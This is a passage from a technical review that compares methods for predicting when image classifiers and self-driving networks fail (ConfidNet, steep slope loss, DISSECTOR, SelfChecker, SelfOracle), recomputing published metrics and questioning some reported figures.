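Their metrics differ in the positive class, which is errors for AUPR-Error and correct predictions for AUPR-Success and "FPR at 95% TPR". Failure AUROC is the same either way. The FPR in that table is the share of errors that the monitor accepts when it also accepts 95% of the correct predictions. The published rates for the small MNIST network confirm this, since it made 90 errors and 3.33%, 5.56% and 10.00% are exactly 3, 5 and 9 out of 90. If errors are the positive class instead, these are the errors missed at an FPR of 5%. The last column below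 converts the published rates into counts.

| Data and classifier | MSP | Dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet | Errors missed at 5% FPR, MSP → ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.70 | 38.22 | 52.18 | 57.37 | 29 → 23 of 195 |
| MNIST, small ConvNet | 35.05 | 38.50 | 35.88 | 45.89 | 5 → 3 of 90 |
| SVHN, small ConvNet | 48.18 | 43.87 | 43.32 | 50.72 | 371 → 339 of 1,186 |
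| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.36 | 46.40 | 38.10 | 49.94 | 371 → 351 of 781 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.99 | 72.59 | 66.82 | 73.68 | 2,310 → 2,143 of 3,404 |
| CamVid road scenes, SegNet | 48.53 | 49.35 | 20.42 | 50.51 | 63.9% → 61.5% of wrong pixels |

The middle columns show AUPR-Error in percent. ConfidNet was best in every row, and its lead over the MSP was largest on MNIST. But the improvement looks much smaller in the number of errors caught. On the small MNIST network, ConfidNet's AUPR-Error was almost 11 percentage points higher, but it caught two more errors at this false alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, it caught 20 more of the 781 errors and still missed 45% of them.

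Failure AUROC also rose only slightly, by 0.19 to 0.70 percentage points. On some measures, Monte Carlo dropout did better than ConfidNet. On CIFAR-100, for example, it had a lower error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage. Trust Score's very low result on CamVid isn't a fair test, because it was so slow to compute that Corbière and colleagues used only a small random sample of the pixels.

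ConfidNet's extra encoder raises the question of whether any second network would have helped as much. Corbière's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), compares ConfidNet with the average of two ordinary classifiers, which takes about as much computation to run. ConfidNet had a higher AUPR-Error on all five image tests, including 54.00% against 48.81% on CIFAR-10. Its lead in failure AUROC was only 0.05 to 0.65 points. The comparison doesn't count any errors that averaging the two classifiers prevents.

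Jaeger and colleagues later tested ConfidNet on a wider range of data and found no method that consistently beat the MSP.

### Too few errors to learn from

The main objection to ConfidNet is that it is trained on the same data as the classifier, which makes few mistakes on that data. The VGG-16 network classified 98.69% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 92.19% of the test images. ConfidNet therefore had about 590 errors and 44,400 correct predictions to learn from. A confidence network that gave every training image a high score would have a low average loss but would not help detect errors.

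The shortage of errors is one reason to use TCP as the target. TCP distinguishes a right answer with a probability of 0.99 from one with 0.45, although both would get the same plain label of "right". The judge can then learn from near misses even when actual errors are rare. On CIFAR-10, training with TCP gave an AUPR-Error of 49.94%, compared with 47.95% for plain labels and cross-entropy. A loss that directly penalizes wrongly ordered pairs gave 44.04%, which is worse than the MSP.

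Corbière and colleagues also tried dividing TCP by the MSP. This ratio is 1 for every right answer and below 1 for every error, so in theory it separates them perfectly. But it removes the differences among right answers, and ConfidNet did worse with it than with TCP alone on SVHN and CIFAR-10. It did slightly better with the ratio on CamVid, where every pixel is a training example and there are many errors.

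The obvious remedy is to train ConfidNet on images the classifier hasn't seen, where the classifier makes more mistakes. Corbière and colleagues tried this with the 10% of the training data they had set aside for validation. The error counts below are estimates based on their accuracies and the dataset sizes. The last three columns show AUPR-Error in percent.

| Data and classifier | Errors in training set | Errors in validation set | ConfidNet, training set | ConfidNet, validation set | MSP |
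|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 910 | 120 | 57.34 | 33.41 | 37.70 |
| MNIST, small ConvNet | 570 | 60 | 43.94 | 34.22 | 35.05 |
| SVHN | 3,260 | 250 | 50.72 | 47.96 | 48.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 590 | 10 (?) | 49.94 | 48.93 | 45.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 1,650 | 73.68 | 73.85 | 71.99 |

In the first three rows, the validation set was so small that it contained far fewer errors than the training set, and ConfidNet did worse than the MSP. On CIFAR-100 the two sets had similar numbers of errors, and the results were almost the same. A larger validation set would contain more errors but leave less data for training the classifier.

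The CIFAR-10 validation accuracy of 99.80% reported in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* is probably a mistake. It is higher than the training accuracy and far above the test accuracy of 92.19%. If the classifier hadn't seen the validation images, it should have made about 390 errors on them instead of 10.

A shortage of errors can't be the only limit on ConfidNet. The CamVid classifier got about two million training pixels wrong, although neighboring pixels are too similar to count as independent examples. SVHN and CIFAR-100 also supplied thousands of errors. Yet on these three datasets ConfidNet closed only about 4% of the gap between the MSP's failure AUROC and a perfect one, compared with 14% and 24% for the two MNIST networks. Perhaps many errors on harder images leave nothing in the features for a second network to detect.

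*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* acknowledges that the limited number of errors is a clear weakness. It suggests creating more errors artificially, for example by heavily distorting the training images, but leaves this to future work. Its main addition is using ConfidNet to choose reliable predictions on unlabeled street scenes, so that a network trained on video-game images can learn from them.

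### Changing the classifier

*Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (Tsiligkaridis, 2020) changes both the classifier and the second network's loss. The classifier outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, and the probability of a class is its $\alpha_k$ divided by the total. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible lists of probabilities. Training penalizes high values for the wrong classes. When this classifier makes a mistake, its TCP usually falls below $1/K$, where the second guarantee applies.

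The second network then learns TCP, with an extra penalty for scoring an error well above $1/K$ or a correct prediction below roughly $1/K$. The loss also has a factor that can give errors more weight, which would address the imbalance directly, but Tsiligkaridis set it to 1 in every experiment, so it had no effect on the results.

Each cell below gives AUPR-Error and then failure AUROC, in percent.

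| Data | Standard, MSP | Standard, learned TCP | Dirichlet, MSP | Dirichlet, learned TCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 47.09 / 91.85 | 46.36 / 91.94 | 61.59 / 92.01 | 63.80 / 93.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.99 / 89.22 | 71.55 / 92.92 | 61.45 / 90.54 | 74.31 / 93.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 62.62 / 86.78 | 69.36 / 88.71 | 67.48 / 86.48 | 73.15 / 88.13 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.47 / 84.90 | 85.85 / 87.06 | 83.85 / 82.97 | 87.30 / 86.96 |

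The full method had the best AUPR-Error on all four datasets, but on the two with the most classes, the standard classifier with learned TCP had a slightly higher AUROC. Tsiligkaridis plays this down, arguing that AUROC is sensitive to imbalance, but AUPR-Error seems to be the more sensitive of the two, since it depends on the error rate and AUROC doesn't. The Dirichlet classifier makes different errors from the standard one, and if it also makes more of them, its AUPR-Error will tend to be higher even if the monitor is no better at ranking. The results for the standard classifier support the original idea. Learned TCP beat the MSP by almost 20 points of AUPR-Error on CIFAR-10, though it made almost no difference on Fashion-MNIST.

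### The steep slope loss

Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, tested learned judges on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. They used ViT and ResNet-50 both as classifiers and as judges. With ViT in both roles, the classifier was right 83.90% of the time. Judges trained with cross-entropy or with ConfidNet's TCP loss accepted almost every prediction. The cross-entropy judge flagged 0.02% of the errors, and the TCP judge flagged none.

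The thresholds partly explain this. For the TCP judge, Luo and colleagues raised an alarm only when the score was below $1/K$, which is 0.001 for ImageNet. A developer could choose a much higher threshold. But the judges also ranked predictions badly, which changing the threshold cannot fix. Failure AUROC was 51.62% for cross-entropy, which is close to guessing, and 60.14% for TCP.

Their remedy is a loss that penalizes a missed error much more than a false alarm. The judge outputs a number $z$, which should be positive for right answers and negative for errors. The loss first squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1 with $s = z/(1+|z|)$. Apart from a constant, the penalty is then

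- $e^{-\alpha^+ s}$ if the classifier was right, and
- $e^{\alpha^- s}$ if it was wrong.

The printed formula has the two signs swapped, which would push the scores in the wrong direction, but the accompanying text describes this version. For the ViT judge, $\alpha^+$ is 1 and $\alpha^-$ is 3, so the worst possible score gives a loss of about 2.7 for a right answer and about 20 for an error. Giving errors more weight in the cross-entropy loss instead didn't work well in their tests.

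With the steep slope loss, the ViT judge caught 38.27% of the errors and raised false alarms on 12.48% of the right answers. Failure AUROC rose to 73.68%, and the other three combinations of judge and classifier also improved. Yet the new loss had the lowest reported AUPR-Error, at 10.26%. This figure can't be right, because with an error rate of 16.1% and an AUROC of 73.68%, AUPR-Error can't be lower than about 24%. Luo and colleagues attribute the low figure to the way the metric responds to judges that accept everything, but they most likely reversed the order of the scores when they computed this column.

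Two features of the experiment weaken the ImageNet case against ConfidNet. Luo and colleagues trained each judge for only one pass through the data, with settings they had tuned for cross-entropy and a related loss, whereas Corbière and colleagues trained for 100 passes before fine-tuning. The ImageNet table also omits the MSP, so it doesn't show whether any of these judges is better than the classifier's own probabilities. On the original datasets, where Luo and colleagues started from ConfidNet's published weights, the steep slope loss made little difference to failure AUROC, which went from 92.12% to 92.22% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.82% to 98.83% on MNIST. AUPR-Error on MNIST fell from 45.89% to 40.86%.

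More recent work has also tried to avoid the second network. *RAT* (2025) measures confidence by the robust radius, which is roughly how far an input can move before the predicted class changes, and trains the classifier itself to make this score more useful. The score comes from the classifier alone, so the method doesn't need a set of errors to train a second network.

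## The view that the inner layers reveal errors: DISSECTOR and SelfChecker

ConfidNet uses one late layer of the classifier, while DISSECTOR and SelfChecker use many and treat the classifier's answer as doubtful when too few layers support it.

The inner layers contain useful information. A network computes each layer from earlier ones, so later layers can discard information about the input but can't add any. If a classifier labels a handwritten 6 as a 1, the features that distinguish a 6 may still be present halfway through the network. The difficulty is finding them without also flagging many correct predictions.

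### Right answers that disappear in later layers

Both methods rest on the idea that a network can reach the right answer early and then change to a wrong one. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, tested this by attaching six small classifiers to the inner layers of ordinary image networks, after about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the computation. Each small classifier shrinks the layer's output and passes it to a single dense layer, which gives a probability for every class. In one version, Kaya and colleagues froze the original network and trained only the small classifiers, so the network's own predictions stayed the same.

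Overthinking occurs when an inner classifier already has the right answer. If the final answer is also right, the remaining layers have only wasted computation, but if it is wrong, the overthinking is destructive.

Kaya and colleagues' main example is VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The final classifier was right on 59% of the test images. On another 16%, or about 39% of the network's errors, it was wrong but at least one inner classifier was right. That share of errors reached 50% in some of their other experiments. On 46 images, only the first inner classifier was right. One shows a banana that the final classifier labeled as ice cream. They think the first classifier relied on the banana's general shape, while the exposed top of the fruit misled the later layers.

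The 16% is an upper limit on what a system could recover, because an image counts if any of the network's seven guesses is right. At run time, nobody knows which guess to trust. When Kaya and colleagues let the frozen network stop at the first prediction with a high enough probability, accuracy rose from 58.6% to at most 60.4%. The right answers that later layers replaced with wrong ones had an average probability of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other right answers.

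Layers also often disagree when the final answer is right. The first inner classifier was right on 24% of the images, and both it and the final classifier were right on 21%. The final classifier was right on 59%, so on 38% of the images it was right and the first inner classifier was wrong. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever these two classifiers differed would therefore raise false alarms on about 64% of the final classifier's right answers. Any monitor of this kind needs a good way to weight the layers.

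Kaya and colleagues' own error indicator, the confusion score, gives all the layers equal weight. For each inner classifier, it sums the absolute differences between that classifier's probabilities and the network's final probabilities. If the final probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and an inner classifier gives (0.2, 0.8), the difference is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The score adds these differences across all six inner classifiers and rescales the total by its mean and spread on the training data.

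On Tiny ImageNet, 228 of VGG-16's 4,135 errors, or 5.5%, had a lower confusion score than the average right answer, while 980 errors, or 24%, had a higher MSP than the average right answer. With these averages as thresholds, the confusion score, which draws on the inner layers, missed fewer errors, but the two thresholds may have different false alarm rates. Right answers had an average MSP of 0.93, and because the MSP can't exceed 1, a minority of low values probably pulled this average down. Most right answers would then be above it, so fewer than half would raise a false alarm. The confusion score has no such limit close to its typical values, so its false alarm rate at the average could well be higher.

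The clearest case for looking inside the network comes from a deliberate attack, and ordinary errors don't usually show up as clearly in the inner layers. Kaya and colleagues used a VGG-16 network with a backdoor, meaning it had been trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. On images with the square, the fourth inner classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final classifier only 12%. Letting the network stop early raised its accuracy on these images to 84%.

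### DISSECTOR

In *DISSECTOR*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) divide inputs into "within-inputs", which a classifier can handle, and "beyond-inputs", which it can't. They expect a network's confidence in its prediction to increase from layer to layer for a within-input, while a beyond-input probably leads to inconsistent predictions in the intermediate layers.

The method has four steps, which Weiss and colleagues summarize in their comparison of monitors:

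1. For each inner layer, train a sub-model that predicts the label directly from that layer's activations. Each sub-model is a perceptron, a very simple network much like Kaya and colleagues' inner classifiers.
2. At run time, record the classifier's final label and the class probabilities from every sub-model.
3. Give each sub-model a support value, which measures how strongly its probabilities favor the final label.
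4. Combine the support values $s_1, \dots, s_L$ into one validity score, using a weight $w_k$ for each layer:

$$\text{validity} = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_L s_L}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_L}$$

The weights can grow linearly, logarithmically or exponentially from layer to layer, so late layers count for more.

In this example, the support value is the final label's probability divided by the sum of that probability and its strongest rival's. Suppose a classifier labels an image of a 6 as a 1. The first sub-model gives "1" a probability of 0.64 and "6" a probability of 0.16, so its support is 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80. The second gives 0.32 and 0.48, for a support of 0.40, and the third gives 0.27 and 0.63, for a support of 0.30. The table compares this image with a real 1 that has the opposite pattern, with layer $k$ weighted by $\ln(k+1)$, $k$ or $e^k$.

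| Image | Support values | Equal weights | Logarithmic | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 labeled as 1 | 0.80, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 1 labeled as 1 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

With equal weights, no threshold can separate the error from the right answer. All three kinds of growing weights separate them, exponential weights by the widest margin.

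The validity score doesn't measure whether confidence increases. Constant support values of 0.80 would give a validity of 0.80, which is higher than any score in the second row. Steep weights also preserve little of the original idea, because they make the score depend almost entirely on features close to the output. In a network with 16 layers and weights of $e^k$, the last three layers would have 95% of the total weight.

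In tests that included CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.8935 for DISSECTOR and a best result of 0.9894, ahead of the best existing techniques. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2022) report that DISSECTOR superseded mMutant, a method for detecting adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. It relies on the assumption that these inputs lie near the boundary between two classes. On adversarial inputs, DISSECTOR had an average AUC of 0.9983.

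Wang and colleagues also report that DISSECTOR improved accuracy in use by up to 16% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on ImageNet. DISSECTOR doesn't correct labels, so the improvement presumably comes from rejecting inputs with low scores. Any reasonably good monitor can raise accuracy this way, and can usually raise it further by rejecting more inputs, so these gains are hard to judge without knowing the coverage.

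The reported running time of 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds is also incomplete. Xiao and colleagues point out that it covers only the analysis of the sub-models' probabilities, which a deployed system must first compute. They measured a much longer time when they included this computation.

DISSECTOR doesn't come with an alarm threshold. Wang and colleagues didn't need one to report AUC, but a developer needs one to decide when to raise an alarm. The developer can choose it the same way as for the MSP, which has no built-in threshold either. Xiao and colleagues count the omission as a weakness because the right threshold depends on the network and the data. The omission matters more when interpreting published results, because Xiao and colleagues had to choose both the threshold and the type of weights to test DISSECTOR, and the F1 they report partly reflects those choices.

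An independent test by Weiss and colleagues was less favorable to DISSECTOR than the original results. They measured how well each monitor separated four kinds of difficult image from ordinary ones, and averaged the AUC over four network architectures. The "invalid" images came from a different dataset, such as images of clothing given to a network that classifies digits. Each cell gives DISSECTOR's AUC and then the MSP's.

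| Data | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.79 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.73 |

The two monitors perform nearly the same in seven of the eight cells. DISSECTOR has a clear lead only on adversarial clothing images, and its AUC there is far below 0.9983. The choice of attack probably explains part of that gap, since Weiss and colleagues note that some attacks are much easier to detect than others. Their test suggests that DISSECTOR's sub-models often add little to the softmax probabilities, as one would expect if the late layers dominate the score, although it doesn't measure error prediction directly.

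### SelfChecker's density estimates

Xiao and colleagues took the idea for SelfChecker directly from Kaya and colleagues. SelfChecker compares each layer's activations with those the same layer produced for the training images of each class, and it has no sub-models to train.

The comparison uses kernel density estimation, a standard way to turn a sample of points into a smooth curve that is high where the points are crowded. The method places a small bell curve on every point and averages them. For $m$ training values $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the estimated density at a new value $x$ is

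$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{mh}\sum_{i=1}^{m} K\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

where $K$ is the bell curve and $h$ is its width. A large $h$ gives a flat, smooth estimate, and a small one gives a spiky estimate.

Suppose a layer has one neuron, which outputs 1, 2 and 3 for three training pictures of cats and 5, 6 and 7 for three of dogs. If it outputs 3.5 for a new picture, the density with $h = 1$ is 0.17 for cats and 0.05 for dogs. SelfChecker takes the class with the highest density, here "cat", as the layer's inferred class.

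Real layers have many neurons, so SelfChecker averages neighboring outputs in the convolutional layers and drops neurons whose output hardly varies. It needs a separate density function for every combination of layer and class, or 1,600 for a 16-layer network with 100 classes. The bell curves also depend on distances between long lists of numbers, and Corbière and colleagues suspected that such distances were Trust Score's weak point.

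The inferred class is the one that fits best, even if none fits well. If a new picture gave an output of 20 in the example above, it would be unlike anything in training, and both densities would be practically zero. The inferred class would still be "dog", because the density for dogs would be higher. If the classifier also predicted "dog", SelfChecker would detect no conflict. Xiao and colleagues therefore assume that the inputs in use resemble the training and validation data, and suggest checking for unfamiliar inputs first. In their preliminary experiments, slight random noise in the test images made little difference.

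Using the density itself as the score has the opposite weakness. Weiss and colleagues tested a monitor that estimates the density of the predicted class alone and treats low values as a warning. Its AUC was between 0.73 and 0.86 on adversarial, corrupted and invalid images, but only 0.17 on ambiguous digits. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the ambiguous digits usually had a higher estimated density than ordinary digits. SelfChecker's comparison between classes might avoid this problem, but Weiss and colleagues didn't test it.

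Xiao and colleagues use low density as the warning sign for self-driving networks, which output a steering angle and so have no classes to compare.

### The vote and the choice of layers

SelfChecker decides whether to raise an alarm by a majority vote of the selected layers. Its confidence score is the share of those layers whose inferred class matches the classifier's label. If the share is below one half, SelfChecker provisionally raises an alarm. The published algorithm also does so on a tie, so one mismatch is enough when SelfChecker selects only two layers.

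Xiao and colleagues illustrate the vote with a small network that has three convolutional layers and labels a 6 as a 1. The inferred classes are 1, 6 and 6. One of the three matches the network's prediction, so the score is 1/3 and SelfChecker raises an alarm. The majority class, 6, is also the correct one. When the network correctly classifies a picture of a 3, the inferred classes are 3, 3 and 2, so the score is 2/3 and SelfChecker raises no alarm.

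These examples differ from the banana in Kaya and colleagues' paper. For the 6, the inferred class is wrong at the first layer and right at the second and third, so the network loses the right answer only after its last convolutional layer. For the 3, the third layer's inferred class is wrong although the final answer is right. SelfChecker derives the inferred classes from its density estimates, and the network never uses them, so a mismatch can be a mistake by the monitor.

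Xiao and colleagues tested the premise by correlating whether a prediction was right with how consistently the layers matched it. The largest p-value across their networks and datasets was about $3 \times 10^{-26}$, so the relationship is real. But with 10,000 images, a correlation of only about 0.1 produces a p-value that small. The test therefore doesn't show that the relationship is strong enough for a useful monitor.

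Some layers give misleading classes, and which ones they are may depend on the predicted label. SelfChecker therefore chooses layers separately for each label:

1. Collect all the validation images that the classifier gave this label.
2. List every possible combination of layers, from single layers up to the full set.
3. For each combination, hold the vote on all the collected images and compute the F1 of the resulting alarms.
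4. Keep the combination with the highest F1.

Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker's layer selection with two simpler methods, one of them random, on VGG-16 and Fashion-MNIST. The random method used as many layers per class as SelfChecker's selection, and all three versions left out the later boosting step.

| Layers | Correct alarms | False alarms | TPR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
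| Random | 280 | 482 | 44.80% | 5.14% | 40.37% |
| All | 209 | 230 | 33.44% | 2.45% | 39.29% |
| Selected | 317 | 329 | 50.72% | 3.51% | 49.88% |

The selected layers are better than the random ones in every column. Compared with using all the layers, selection catches 108 more errors but also raises 99 more false alarms. Xiao and colleagues conclude that using more layers doesn't make a better checker. This fits Kaya and colleagues' results, in which the earliest inner classifier was wrong about most images that the network's final output got right.

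SelfChecker can have very few errors from which to select layers. The ConvNet on MNIST made 64 errors on 10,000 test images. If it made about as many on the 10,000 validation images, SelfChecker had only about six errors per label to choose among 255 combinations of the network's eight layers. Several combinations would probably have the same or nearly the same F1, and the choice between them might depend on one or two images. The chosen layers may therefore be rather arbitrary, although this doesn't inflate the reported test results, which come from separate images.

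### Boosting

After the vote, SelfChecker confirms or reverses the decision with a second check, which Xiao and colleagues call the boosting strategy. This check accounts for the mistakes the classifier tends to make. For example, a classifier may often confuse a 1 with a 7 but hardly ever with a 2.

Suppose the vote flags 100 validation images that the classifier labelled "1", of which 40 are really ones, 30 are sevens, 20 are sixes and 10 are twos. For each true class, SelfChecker searches for the layers that infer it most accurately. For simplicity, assume it finds the same three layers for every class, with an accuracy of 90%. SelfChecker then calculates a weight for each class by multiplying the accuracy by a share of the flagged images. For "1", the share is 40 of all 100 images, so the weight is 0.36. For the other classes, the share is out of the 60 real errors, so the weights are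 0.45 for "7", 0.30 for "6" and 0.15 for "2".

At run time, SelfChecker multiplies each class's weight by the fraction of layers that infer that class. For the image of a 6 whose layers infer 1, 6 and 6, the scores are 0.12 for "1" and 0.20 for "6". The classifier labelled the image "1", but "6" scores higher, so SelfChecker keeps the alarm. If the layers inferred 1, 6 and 2 instead, the vote would still flag the image, but the scores would be 0.12 for "1", 0.10 for "6" and 0.05 for "2". The classifier's label would then have the highest score, so SelfChecker would cancel the alarm.

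SelfChecker can also use the same check to add an alarm when the vote supports the classifier. It does so if a similar calculation, with its own layers and weights, favors another class.

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-20. The CIFAR-100 counts below follow from the published rates.

| Data | Boosting | Correct alarms | False alarms | TPR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
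| Fashion-MNIST | No | 402 | 323 | 55.37% | 3.48% | 55.41% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 376 | 91 | 51.79% | 0.98% | 63.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 2,571 | 930 | 84.35% | 13.38% | 78.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 2,468 | 493 | 80.97% | 7.09% | 82.14% |

On the clothing images, boosting removed 232 false alarms and 26 correct ones, raising precision from 55% to 81%. Without boosting, SelfChecker's F1 on this network would be below the 58.74% that Xiao and colleagues measured for ConfidNet.

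A vote that required more layers to disagree might remove many of the same false alarms, but the ablation doesn't include one. Such a vote would also be coarse, because with five selected layers the confidence score can take only six values. A developer therefore can't set SelfChecker to an exact false alarm rate, as they can with the MSP or DISSECTOR.

### The alternative prediction

When SelfChecker raises an alarm, it also gives an alternative prediction, the class with the highest boosted score. Xiao and colleagues call this prediction advice. For the misread 6, the advice is "6". A system could use the advice when no person is available to check the image.

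Replacing the flagged labels with this advice raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points on the three datasets with ten classes, and lowered it by 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. These small net changes are the difference between larger numbers of corrections and new mistakes. SelfChecker's advice always differs from the classifier's label, so it is wrong on every false alarm. The number of errors it corrected is therefore the net gain plus the number of false alarms. All counts in the table are approximate and are for 10,000 test images.

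| Data and classifier | Errors caught | False alarms | Net change in right answers | Errors corrected | Share of caught errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet | 40 | 23 | +1 | 24 | 60% |
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 84 | 31 | +34 | 65 | 77% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvNet | 327 | 47 | +21 | 68 | 21% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-16 | 293 | 81 | +3 | 84 | 29% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 376 | 91 | +6 | 97 | 26% |
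| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 1,210 | 164 | +18 | 182 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 386 | 107 | +24 | 131 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 413 | 59 | +3 | 62 | 15% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2,797 | 439 | −63 | 376 | 13% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 2,468 | 493 | −67 | 426 | 17% |

The advice is good on digits and poor on most of the other images. For two of the CIFAR-10 networks, it corrected 15% of the caught errors, while guessing at random among the other nine classes would correct 11%. The alarms are much more useful than the advice. A person who checked the 1,374 flagged images from the CIFAR-10 ConvNet could correct about 1,210 errors, while the automatic advice gained 18 right answers overall.

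Xiao and colleagues attribute the loss on CIFAR-100 to its larger number of classes and to having only 100 validation images per class, compared with 1,000 on CIFAR-10. They found that the advice helped when there were more than 200 validation images per class. They also argue that even small gains matter in a self-driving car, which makes tens of decisions every second. But they compare the advice only with the classifier's original answer. The classifier's second choice would be a more demanding comparison, and it requires no extra computation.

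The 2022 version, SelfChecker++, bases its advice on a generated image instead of the inner layers. When an input triggers an alarm, a generative network produces a similar image that fits the training data better, and the classifier's label for this image becomes the advice. In one example, the classifier mistook a 7 with a crooked middle bar for a 1. The bar is straight in the generated image, which the classifier labels correctly. In tests that included adversarial images, Xiao and colleagues report an average advice accuracy of 69.57%, compared with 51.20% for the original SelfChecker.

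### What the inner layers cost to use

Both methods need access to the network's activations. A company that buys classifications from an outside provider may get only labels or probabilities, so it can compute the MSP at most. SelfChecker also needs the activations from the training images, because every density estimate is an average over them. For a 16-layer network with 40,000 training images, this means 640,000 lists of activations, although the filtering makes the lists shorter.

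Xiao and colleagues object that developers have to build DISSECTOR's sub-models by hand, which takes time. This seems fixable, since Kaya and colleagues used one simple rule to place their inner classifiers in four different architectures. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, training the inner classifiers took 25 passes of 1.4 minutes each, about a tenth of the time needed for the original network, which took 100 passes of 3.4 minutes. The inner classifiers hardly changed the computation per image, but they took up memory. VGG-16 grew from 21.2 to 26.8 million parameters, and MobileNet, a network designed to be small, from 3.4 to 11.2 million.

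SelfChecker's layer search is harder to scale. A network with $L$ layers has $2^L - 1$ possible combinations, and SelfChecker tries them all for every class:

| Layers | Combinations per class |
|---|---|
| 8 | 255 |
| 16 | 65,535 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |
| 50 | about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ |

The search happens only once, before deployment, and was manageable for the 8- to 20-layer networks that Xiao and colleagues tested. But at a billion combinations per second, searching a 50-layer network would take about 13 days per class, and searching a 100-layer network about 40 trillion years. A developer could restrict the search to a few layers. Six positions, as in Kaya and colleagues' networks, would leave only 63 combinations, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether the alarms would be as good.

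Very shallow networks have the opposite problem, because they offer few layers to compare. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and judging by their 2022 averages, it may be serious. SelfChecker's average FPR was 2.04% over ten combinations of network and dataset. SelfChecker++ averaged 5.77% over those ten and two more, ResNet-20 on MNIST and the eight-layer ConvNet on CIFAR-100. If the first ten results stayed about the same, the two new ones must average about 24%. ResNet-20 probably raised very few false alarms on MNIST, so the ConvNet's FPR on CIFAR-100 may have been close to 50%.

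## The view that unfamiliar inputs predict failure: SelfOracle

A network learns from its training data, so it is probably most likely to fail on inputs unlike that data. If so, a monitor that has examples of familiar inputs can estimate the risk of failure on a new input without using the network's probabilities, inner layers or answer.

This idea suits self-driving networks that keep a car in its lane. They turn an image from a front camera into a steering angle, so they have no MSP. A single steering angle is also hard to judge, because the best angle for a new situation is usually unknown and a small error does no harm if the next few angles correct it. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces SelfOracle, which is designed to predict misbehaviors of the whole car, defined as collisions or departures from the road.

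### From reconstruction error to an alarm

SelfOracle's autoencoder compresses each image into a list of numbers that is too short to keep every detail, so it learns to keep what its training images have in common. After training on sunny roads, it should rebuild another sunny road well and a snowstorm badly. For an image with $n$ pixel values $x_i$ and a reconstruction with values $x'_i$, the reconstruction error is

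$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The full method has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on images of normal driving.
2. Compute the reconstruction error of each training image, and fit a Gamma distribution to these errors. This is a smooth curve for positive quantities, with a longer tail on the high side.
3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate $\varepsilon$ for normal driving, and set the threshold $\theta$ so that a share $\varepsilon$ of the fitted curve lies above it.
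4. On the road, average the errors of the last $k$ frames and raise an alarm if the average reaches $\theta$.

No step needs an example of a crash. Weiss and Tonella, who both worked on SelfOracle, recommend setting thresholds for classifiers the same way.

In one example from the paper, the fitted Gamma distribution has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. For a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold is the distribution's 99th percentile, about 0.065. For a 5% false alarm rate, it is about 0.056.

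Suppose the errors on five successive frames are 0.050, 0.090, 0.052, 0.055 and 0.048. The second error, perhaps caused by brief glare, is well above 0.065, but the average is 0.059, so SelfOracle raises no alarm at the 1% setting, though it does at the 5% setting.

Stocco and colleagues fit a curve because high errors are rare in normal driving. If no training image had an error above 0.08, simple counting would estimate a false alarm rate of zero at that threshold, which is too optimistic. The fit worked well at the 5% setting, where the best autoencoder raised false alarms in 4.6% of normal driving, but at the 1% setting the rate was only 0.2%. But in *MarMot*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) found that no standard distribution fitted the scores of some of the monitors they tested, so they set each threshold in proportion to the highest score in the training data.

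### Counting windows before a crash

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in Udacity's driving simulator. They used three publicly available driving networks: Epoch, Chauffeur and Nvidia's DAVE-2. All three learned from ten laps of human driving on each of three tracks, and could drive several laps in normal conditions without a misbehavior.

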